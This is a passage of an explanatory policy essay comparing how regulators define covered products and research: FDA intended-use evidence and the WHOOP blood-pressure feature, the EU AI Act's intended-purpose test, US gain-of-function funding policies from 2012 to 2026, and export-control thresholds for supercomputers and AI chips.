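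Because almost any relevant evidence can count toward intended use, a company cannot always tell in advance what intended use the FDA will find for its product. Some commenters called the rule unconstitutionally vague for that reason. The FDA pointed out that courts had repeatedly rejected vagueness challenges to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and that manufacturers had had little difficulty understanding the rule over nearly seventy years.

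### What knowledge of off-label use proves

Doctors may use most authorised medical products for purposes the FDA has not authorised, and manufacturers often know about this off-label use. The rule used to require manufacturers who knew of an unapproved use to supply adequate labelling for it, which suggested that knowing about a use was the same as intending it. The FDA proposed deleting this requirement in 2015. According to the FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021), the agency then issued a 2017 version that kept the requirement and arguably strengthened it, which set off "a firestorm". That version never took effect.

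Under the 2021 text, a firm does not intend a new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using its product that way. The FDA refused a request to delete "solely", because it wants to be able to combine such knowledge with other evidence. For example, if a company's sales staff describe a drug's approved use to doctors whose patients are outside the approved group, the visits alone would not establish a new intended use, but they might help establish one alongside other evidence.

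The protection applies only to products that are legally on the market for at least one medical use. A company that sells its product as non-medical doesn't get it. In one case, a jury convicted staff at a Minnesota shop who sold synthetic marijuana as incense marked "not for human consumption", knowing that customers bought it as a drug.

### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

WHOOP sells a fitness wristband with a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* explains that the wearer calibrates the feature once with an ordinary blood pressure cuff, and it then estimates blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. WHOOP said the feature was for wellness, not for diagnosing or treating any condition. It relied on a provision in which Congress excluded software from the definition of a device if the software is for encouraging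 a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

The FDA rejected this argument in a warning letter of July 14, 2025 (*WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755*). It held that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the maker says. It also cited the feature's green, yellow and orange gauge, and WHOOP's statement that higher blood pressure may indicate poor sleep. The FDA found WHOOP's disclaimers "insufficient to outweigh" the design, and some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension despite them. The FDA warned that a falsely low reading could lead someone with hypertension to delay treatment.

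In *WHOOP, There It Is*, medical-technology consultant Blythe Karow thought the "inherent association" argument went too far, since it would also make a bathroom scale a medical device for diagnosing obesity. She objected that the FDA gave no figures for how many people were misusing the feature. But she thought WHOOP had hurt its own case by advertising "medical-grade" insights and selling the feature in its top subscription tier, together with functions the FDA had cleared as medical.

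In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance under which wearables that estimate blood pressure by optical sensing can count as wellness products, provided their makers do not claim that the data or insights are "medical-grade". Karow wrote that month that WHOOP seemed to have changed little except to remove such claims. In June the FDA told WHOOP that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against the modified feature, citing the new guidance and changes to the product and its labelling. The agency did not list the changes or concede that the feature had never been a device.

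The FDA's evidence rule worked as designed, since WHOOP received a warning letter despite its disclaimer. The dispute ended after the agency relaxed its policy and the company changed its wording, but the wristband still estimates blood pressure. Unless the other changes made the estimates more reliable or easier to interpret, a false reading poses much the same risk to a user with hypertension as before.

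### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies a similar idea to AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately, by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The company that develops a system and puts it on the market is its provider, and an organisation that uses it is a deployer. Article 3(12), as quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

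All of that evidence comes from the provider. Unlike the FDA's rule, the definition does not mention the product's design or the identity of its customers. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses that are outside the intended purpose but that the provider can predict.

A system can enter the high-risk class in two ways under Article 6:

- It is a safety component of a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and the product must undergo an assessment by an independent body.
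- Its intended use is on the list in Annex III. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* gives surveillance, emergency services, human resources, personal insurance and financial risk scoring as examples.

Providers of high-risk systems must meet standards for training data, keep technical documentation and show that the system conforms to the Act. Providers decide for themselves whether their system is high-risk, although national authorities supervise those decisions.

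A list of uses goes out of date more slowly than a numerical threshold. Software that ranks job applicants is still hiring software after its maker replaces the technique behind it. But the list can miss new uses, so the Act provides for a yearly review and lets the Commission add uses without a full amendment.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

Someone other than the original provider may choose the purpose that makes a system risky. The FDA's rule requires a distributor who intends a new use to supply labelling for it. Article 25 of the AI Act goes further and treats a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party as the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to screen job applicants could become a provider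 because it changed the chatbot's purpose, even if it wrote no code.

The employer would then have to document a system that it did not build. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that the original provider must give the employer technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing, and it allows fines for failing to do so. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer may therefore have the full set of duties while the company that understands the system owes it no help under this rule. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires a written agreement on technical assistance between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but a supplier that forbids high-risk use has little reason to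 sign one.

### General-purpose systems and exclusion clauses

The maker of a hiring tool has to say what the tool is for in order to sell it, but the maker of a general-purpose model doesn't have to name any particular use. A chatbot built on such a model can draft emails, screen applicants or assess borrowers. DLA Piper (2026) concludes that the user, not the provider, determines the intended purpose of such a system. If that were the whole rule, a provider could avoid the high-risk duties by not stating a purpose.

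The Commission's draft guidelines close that route. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose, and the system is therefore high-risk. This applies particularly where the system can perform those uses and they are reasonably foreseeable.

That gives providers a strong incentive to write exclusions, which can keep a system out of the high-risk class and remove the provider's duty to help a deployer that changes the system's purpose. Law firms have advised accordingly. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) recommends that providers avoid language promoting high-risk uses unless they mean to sell a high-risk system. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally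 published* suggests that providers of broadly applicable systems may want to revisit their sales materials and terms of use.

Under the draft, an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. For example, a company could not rely on terms that forbid use in recruitment while advertising a customer that ranks job applicants with its chatbot. The same approach would work against a company that, like Tesla in California, describes a product differently to customers and regulators.

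The intended-purpose test works less well against a chatbot provider that excludes recruitment in every document but does nothing to prevent it. The chatbot can still rank applicants, and an employer's use of it for this is arguably foreseeable misuse, which is outside the intended purpose. In the surgeons' gloves case, by contrast, the customer's actual use was evidence against the manufacturer. An exclusion reduces risk if the provider enforces it, for instance by blocking the excluded use, much as a device maker locks an unreviewed function. Otherwise, it mainly shifts the legal duties to the deployer.

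The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published them on May 19, 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component", on which much of the Annex I route depends. The preamble to the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now qualifies if it has a safety function or if its failure would endanger health and safety or property. It has a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce such risks.

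A new paragraph excludes systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation unrelated to safety. The next paragraph still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that schedules a lift's stops to save energy would normally be excluded, but not if a fault in it could make the lift move with its doors open. The provider's stated purpose can therefore make a component high-risk, but it cannot exempt one whose failure would be dangerous. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, so most of the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply to it directly.

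The high-risk duties now start later because technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance were not ready. The date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for products and safety components under Annex I.

The delay also exempts more systems from the duties. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. A hiring tool for private employers launched in November 2027 would therefore be exempt unless its design changed significantly, but the same tool launched in January 2028 would be covered from the start.

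For one kind of harm, the Omnibus does not let a provider rely on its stated purpose. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended for this, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and whose design, training or capabilities make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A provider of a general image generator therefore cannot rely on terms of service that forbid such use. It has to show that its safeguards are adequate, which is harder to judge than whether its documents are consistent, and the required standard will rise as the state of the art improves.

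## US policy on dangerous pathogen research, 2012 to 2026

Foreseeability, which the EU now applies to image generators, has been part of US policy on dangerous pathogen research since 2012. In gain-of-function research, scientists make a virus or bacterium more contagious, deadlier or harder to treat in order to learn how a disease might evolve or to prepare vaccines. But the altered organism could escape, and someone else could use the results to make a weapon. The federal government controls such work mainly through the conditions on its research grants, so scientists must be able to determine from its definition whether a project is covered before anyone does the experiment.

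### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The 2012 policy followed an international dispute over whether journals should publish two studies of how bird flu might spread between mammals. It applied to research on 15 named agents and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola, smallpox and highly pathogenic bird flu, if the work could have any of seven effects:

- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine
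- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

A project that met both tests counted as "dual use research of concern" only if people could foreseeably misapply its results to cause serious harm. A companion policy in 2014 made universities responsible for screening their own research. They had to check whether a project produced, aimed to produce, or could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce one of the seven effects.

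The list made most cases easy to decide, because a scientist working on anything not on it could stop after the first test. But it left out coronaviruses, one of which later caused the COVID-19 pandemic, so the policy did not cover research on them. The policy also could not cover organisms that nobody had yet discovered or made.

### The 2017 framework and its three reviews

In 2014 the government paused funding for certain research that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a new framework. The framework covered research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one made more transmissible or more virulent. It did not include a list of agents.

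To qualify, the pathogen had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, which excluded a virus that spreads very fast but kills only a small share of the people it infects. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that a federal advisory board wanted to stop requiring a high fatality rate, because COVID-19 had devastated the world without having one.

The agency funding the research, usually part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), decided which proposals to send to HHS for special review. HHS reviewed three projects in the framework's first five years. This could mean that very little research was dangerous enough to need review, or that the funding agencies read the definition narrowly. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that HHS had never set a standard for the meaning of "reasonably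 anticipated". Funders could interpret the phrase differently, so HHS could not be sure it was seeing all the research it ought to review. The office recommended that HHS set a standard.

The problem had already come up in October 2022, when researchers at Boston University posted results on a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus, Omicron and an early strain from 2020. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the laboratory mice infected with it. Omicron killed none, and the early strain killed all. The university said that the research was not gain-of-function, because the hybrid was less deadly than the early strain. Critics said that it was, because the hybrid was deadlier than Omicron.

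Officials at the NIH institute that had funded the laboratory said they should have heard about the experiment in advance, so they could decide whether it needed review. The university replied that its own biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work. It also said the federal grants had paid for tools and methods rather than the experiment itself, so it had no duty to tell the institute. The two sides therefore disagreed about who had paid for the experiment as well as what it had done. A clearer definition of "reasonably anticipated" would not have settled either point. Whether a hybrid is "enhanced" depends on which of its two parents it is compared with. That December, Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022), in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, called for a "policy reset".

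### "Reasonably anticipated"

In May 2024, the White House published a replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which merged the earlier policies and sorted covered research into two categories. Category 1 kept the 2012 policy's structure, with a much longer list of agents and nine outcomes instead of seven. Category 2 replaced the 2017 framework. It had no fixed list and applied to research that could be expected to produce or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential, or to recreate an extinct one. A pathogen no longer had to be highly virulent to qualify, only likely to cause "moderate to severe disease" and to spread uncontrollably.

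The policy also supplied the standard the auditors had asked for. An outcome is reasonably anticipated if people with relevant scientific expertise "would expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen. The standard excludes outcomes they consider technically possible but highly unlikely.

The 2024 test classifies research by what experts foresee, not by the researcher's motive. If two laboratories propose the same experiment, one to design a vaccine and the other out of curiosity, the experts' forecast is the same, and so is the classification. A scientist who hopes for an outcome that experts consider almost impossible is outside the definition unless that outcome occurs. Tesla could tell California that it meant a feature to remain at Level 2, but a virologist's declaration of a harmless aim would not have affected the classification.

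The test also adjusts as knowledge grows. Once scientists learn that a type of change tends to make a virus more transmissible, they will expect the same result from similar experiments, and the definition will cover them without an amendment. But experts have the least evidence to base a forecast on when an experiment is unlike any done before, which is also when a forecast matters most.

The 2024 policy made some progress on what an enhanced pathogen should be compared with. It defined such a pathogen by the threat it might pose, "regardless of its progenitor agent". For Category 1, the U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) gave examples in which the new pathogen is more virulent or transmissible than the "wild-type", meaning the form found in nature. That helps with an altered version of one virus, but a hybrid of two natural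 strains has two wild types it could be compared with.

Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the new rules would send more studies to special review but were narrower than a proposal from the previous year. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had campaigned for tighter rules for more than a decade, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways than the old guidance". But some of the university staff who had to apply it found it ambiguous.

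### The 2025 order and the tuberculosis projects

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), research institutions had already prepared plans and procedures for the 2024 rules. NIH withdrew its notice on how to apply them.

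The order brought back the seven effects of 2012 without the 15 agents. It covered research that could have significant consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" one of the effects. The test was now whether researchers intended or produced an effect, no longer whether experts predicted it. Read literally, if a scientist had a different aim but could easily foresee that the work would make a virus more contagious, the order would not have covered the work until that happened. Several experts quoted in Science at the time thought the order was too broad. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, they feared it would curtail studies with little risk and high potential benefit.

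In June 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) set out how the agency would terminate or suspend such research. Huxiu's Chinese-language account of the dispute, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that the government paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The government also paused some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

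Category 1 of the 2024 policy covered most of the pathogens that NIH places in its second-highest risk group, but it explicitly excluded several, including HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium. A list can record a decision that an agent does not need extra oversight. The order had no list, so it kept none of these exceptions. A definition based only on effects will often cover tuberculosis research, because drug resistance is one of the effects and also one of the main problems in treating the disease.

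### "Seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving"

The new policy was due within 120 days of the order, but the White House took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20 and released on July 28, forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Earlier policies had required reviews and safeguards. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the new ban the first explicit prohibition.

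Research with a biological agent falls under the ban if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are nearly the same as the effects in the 2012 policy, but the term "biological agent" now includes any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, or damage equipment or natural resources.

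The three verbs in the first condition cover intent, result and risk, and the "or" between them means that any one is enough. "Seeks" covers a scientist who is trying for an outcome that experts consider unlikely. "Has a substantial risk" covers one who describes a harmless aim but proposes an experiment likely to go further. If an outcome occurs that neither the scientist nor the experts expected, "achieves" covers the project from that moment. California's newest definition of a self-driving car, "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at a given level, uses "or" in a similar way but has no equivalent of the "substantial risk" test.

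Reviewers can judge a project's aims and risk from its proposal, but they can discover that it has achieved an outcome covered by the definition only after the dangerous organism exists. That part of the definition therefore cannot prevent the first occurrence, though it can stop the work from continuing. A scientist whose research may have met the definition must halt it immediately and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours.

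Ordinary research on infectious disease often changes an organism's resistance, stability or the hosts it can infect. The definition also requires societal consequences, and whether it excludes enough ordinary research depends on that phrase. The policy gives examples, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or trade losses in an important farm commodity, but no number of deaths, patients or dollars. It requires only that the research "could" have such a result, much as a proposed US ban on superintelligent AI relies on the words "could lead to". The harm can also come from an "information hazard", knowledge from the research that might be dangerous even if the organism never leaves the laboratory.

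A footnote makes the definition harder to apply by stating that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and that this benefit "should be weighed against" the possible harm. If the weighing is part of the definition, two reviewers who agree about an experiment's risk could classify it differently because they disagree about its value. The scientist's purpose would then count in the project's favour, although it made no difference to the "reasonably anticipated" test.

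### "Potential" research and non-trivial likelihood

The 2026 policy also defines a category wider than the banned research, called potential dangerous gain-of-function research. It covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. The government may fund this work only after an independent body has reviewed it to ensure that it does not meet the definition of the banned research.

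The policy defines having "the potential" as a likelihood that relevant experts would consider non-trivial. The 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated" in the same words, and both definitions exclude outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The forecast that used to help bring research under oversight now helps bring it into the outer category, and research that poses a higher risk is banned. The bands for research that could have serious consequences for society are as follows.

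| Prospect of a listed outcome | Classification | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | Outside both categories | No special review |
| Non-trivial likelihood | Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Allowed only after independent review |
| Substantial risk, or the project seeks or achieves the outcome | Dangerous gain-of-function | Prohibited |

The policy sets no threshold at which a non-trivial likelihood becomes a substantial risk. If experts put the chance of a listed outcome at 10 percent, most people would call that non-trivial, but they could reasonably disagree about whether it is substantial. Whether the project gets a review or a ban depends on the answer. The definition also leaves unclear whether "substantial" refers only to the probability of the outcome or also to its severity. If severity counts, a 1 percent chance of a pandemic is a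 larger risk than a 10 percent chance of a local crop failure.

The wording adds further uncertainty. The policy defines "has the potential", but the category itself uses "could potentially result in". The two phrases presumably mean the same thing, but a cautious university lawyer might read the second more broadly. Under the instructions for projects already under way, a scientist should halt a federally funded project that has not been through independent review if it "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research". Taken literally, this means stopping when there is a non-trivial likelihood that the project will come to have a non-trivial likelihood of a listed outcome.

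### Attestation with audit

Scientists classify their own projects first, as they did under the earlier policies, because they know the most about their plans. Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. An official at the university certifies that the application is accurate. If the project might be covered, the scientist and a university committee of at least five qualified members prepare an initial analysis of its risks and benefits.

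The funding agency then checks the attestations for the proposals it is considering and looks for covered research that the applicants have not identified. It sends potential cases to a single independent review body for the whole government, which should make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 if the project is urgent. The funding agency makes the final decision. If it funds the project, the university committee must check at least once a year that the scientist is following the agreed safeguards.

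To keep scientists from avoiding independent review by simply answering "no", the policy has the agencies send negative attestations to the review body as well, which may randomly audit up to 25 percent of them each year. If it audited 25 percent, a laboratory that submitted four false negative attestations in a year would have about a 68 percent chance of having at least one audited. At 5 percent, the chance would be about 19 percent. The policy sets no minimum, so either rate would comply, as would no auditing at all.

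Even so, a university scientist who considers a project out of scope has to sign a statement, which auditors can compare with the proposal and later with the results. This is a much stronger check than New York City has on employers who decide that their hiring tools are out of scope.

A scientist or institution that deliberately makes a false attestation can lose current federal funding and be barred from life sciences grants for up to five years. Grant agreements must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, a phrase from the False Claims Act. Under that law, the government can recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for money, and private whistleblowers can sue on its behalf. A violation by one scientist may also count as a violation by the whole institution.

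A scientist can face the same five-year penalty for failing "to recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research", which could be an honest mistake. Scientists who are unsure what counts as "substantial" therefore have good reason to declare a project or drop it. Declaring it means writing a risk assessment and waiting for the review body, and the project may still be banned, so some will probably choose an easier subject. The penalties make people less likely to disguise dangerous research, but they also discourage more harmless research when the definition is vaguer.

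### Privately funded and computational research

The ban applies to federally funded research. A university that receives federal life sciences funding must also screen its privately funded projects and report any covered ones to its main federal funder every year, but the policy does not forbid those projects. The policy "strongly" encourages, but does not require, institutions with no federal funding to adopt similar procedures. Failing to do so may affect their eligibility for federal funding later, which matters little to a company that never intends to apply for a federal grant.

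A scientist who cannot get federal money for an experiment could find a private sponsor or move the work to a private company. The experiment would be just as dangerous, and the government might never hear of it if the company had no federal funding. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require a statute. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that a group of federal agencies will explore ways to cover privately funded work.

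The other gap is research done entirely on computers. A scientist may use software to design a new form of biological agent without breaching the ban, unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent in a laboratory. This fits a definition concerned with dangerous organisms, since a design cannot infect anyone, but it fits less well with the statement that serious consequences can include an information hazard, because a design is information that other people could use in a laboratory that receives no federal money.

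Officials have known about this gap for years. Zimmer and Mueller reported in 2022 that the advisory board was discussing software that might be used to find ways to make a pathogen spread faster. The 2024 policy offered only voluntary guidance on computational work. The new policy has the White House convene a group of agencies to monitor developments involving both biology and artificial intelligence (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). The group has no stated deadline for proposing rules.

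### Lists against risk-based definitions

The policy describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy combines "multiple, complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard", and that this makes researchers, institutions and funders accountable. It adds that the policy does not aim to impede basic or applied research.

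There is a good argument against relying on lists. The 2012 list had no coronaviruses, and the government took years to replace it. The officials who expanded the list in 2024 conceded in their guidance that it was "difficult to anticipate all possible DURC" (dual use research of concern) and urged scientists to watch for risky work on other agents. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH policy official, told a Senate committee that policy seldom moves as quickly as science and that oversight needs flexible instruments. An effects-based definition can apply to an organism that does not yet exist. The 2026 policy bans funding for the creation of mirror organisms, microbes built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those in natural life, which some scientists fear could threaten all living things. But the policy names them in a footnote, in effect a one-item list, instead of leaving readers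 to infer the ban from its general definition.

The claim that the standard is clear is harder to defend. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch, who had praised the 2024 policy for its clarity, as saying that agencies could apply the new one in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism carries particular weight because he wants stricter controls and would be expected to welcome a ban. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, was harsher, telling Reardon that the policy seemed meant "to put a chill on" any research connected with infectious disease.

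The policy's text offers little evidence of the motive Gronvall suggests, since it expressly permits the development of medical countermeasures. The policy could still discourage research unintentionally. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) objected that it "broadly defines several categories of research" whose loss would weaken the response to future outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness.

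A regulator can use both a list and a general definition. The 2024 policy used a list for one category and a forecast for the other, and its guidance included worked examples of research that would and would not be covered. A list of examples can go out of date without leaving a gap if the general definition still applies to everything else. Examples of exempt research would be especially useful under the 2026 policy, because scientists need to know when they can safely attest that a project is not covered. Such examples might have spared many of the tuberculosis projects.

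### The guidance due in November 2026

Much of what is unclear could still change, because the policy leaves the review standards to guidance from the funding agencies. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue this guidance to research institutions, a period that ended on November 17, 2026. Another gives department heads 180 days, which will end on January 16, 2027. The independent review body was due within 90 days, by October 18, 2026.

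NIH, the largest funder of this research, appears to have missed the November date. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, included NIH notices on other subjects as recent as November 16. In late November it still listed the pathogen policy among future changes to watch, cited no NIH guidance on it, and advised institutions to keep monitoring the agencies.

The delay affects the paused projects most. NIH said in its July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that it was still working with other parts of the government on how to implement the policy. Research that NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous remains suspended until the agency's own requirements are in place. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) dates the suspension to June 2025, so some scientists have now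 waited about a year and a half to learn whether the definition covers their work.

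## US export controls on supercomputers and AI chips

US export controls define the covered hardware with numbers. This gives exporters of fast computers a clearer rule than scientists have under the 2026 pathogen policy, where they can't tell exactly where a "substantial risk" begins. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, publishes a performance limit, and a company needs a licence to send anything above it to certain countries. These limits apply to a machine's speed in operations per second, not to training compute.

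The US government has used performance thresholds to limit supercomputer exports since the early 1990s and AI chip exports since 2022. Ordinary computers soon exceeded the supercomputer thresholds. The chip maker Nvidia designed products to stay under the first AI chip thresholds.

### Supercomputer limits, 1992 to 2002

A supercomputer can help a country design nuclear weapons, work on encryption or manage a battlefield. For more than a decade, US export rules rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditors, explained that the rating indicated raw speed, not how well a machine would perform a given task.

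*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limits from 1992. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers with different limits. The rows from 1996 onwards show the limits for Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Date | Exports needed a licence above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
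| Announced July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| Announced February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| Announced January 2001 | 85,000 |
| Announced January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) noted that machines rated at 2,000 MTOPS, considered high-performance in 1995, would soon be on sale in the tens of thousands. Companies also planned to sell single chips above that level by early 2000. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, more than six times the 958 MTOPS of the supercomputer engineers had used to design the F-22 fighter.

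Officials based each new limit mainly on which computers were about to go on sale. In August 2000 they expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the President's justification discussed only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to that level. The 2002 limit of 190,000 matched the rating of a popular 32-processor server. The White House had conceded in 1999 that no definite line separated computers with military uses from the rest. The limits therefore depended on which computers the government thought it could still control, and had little to do with how dangerous those computers were.

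From 1996 to 2000 the Tier 3 limit also depended on the buyer's purpose, which proved hard to check. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer, without a licence, to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army. A congressional committee later found that the difference between private and state-owned Chinese companies was unclear. The US government stopped distinguishing between civilian and military buyers in August 2000.

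Buyers could also link many small computers, none of which needed a licence. GAO reported that such clusters, built from readily available parts, had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. A computing centre in India was advertising its own cluster design despite being on the Commerce Department's list of suspect buyers. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective. The controls may still have caused some inconvenience, since officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

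### Why the measure changed in 2006

Raising the threshold could not fix the flaws in MTOPS, which depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast the machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments had already called MTOPS a poor benchmark for export control.

By January 2001 the Clinton administration wanted to abandon most of the controls. The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) concluded that there was no longer an effective way to control computer hardware. But a 1997 statute, reproduced in the U.S. Code, had written MTOPS into law. The administration raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS and asked Congress to repeal the relevant provisions. The House rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

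The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the measure in April 2006. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors performed for multimedia. Counting them could double a machine's apparent scientific power. The formula also arguably underrated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were more important for national security work.

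The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. It multiplies a vector processor's speed by a weight of 0.9 and any other processor's by 0.3. BIS set the limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, which is about 0.83 trillion actual operations a second for a vector machine and 2.5 trillion for any other.

The formula suited the supercomputers of 2006, but it leaves out operations on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, which now make up much of the computation on AI chips. BIS needed yet another measure for these chips.

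### The October 2022 rule and Nvidia's A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. First, its processing performance, calculated as its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. A chip could reach that with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Second, its interconnect speed, the rate at which it could exchange data with other chips, had to be at least 600 gigabytes a second.

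The second condition had a sensible basis because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A graphics card for games doesn't need a fast connection to other chips, even if it can calculate quickly.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives a processing performance of 4,992, just above the limit. The A100's interconnect runs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the chip met both conditions. About a month after BIS announced the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes a second. It met only one condition and needed no licence. Because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher speed, Nvidia had to make sure customers could not restore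 it.

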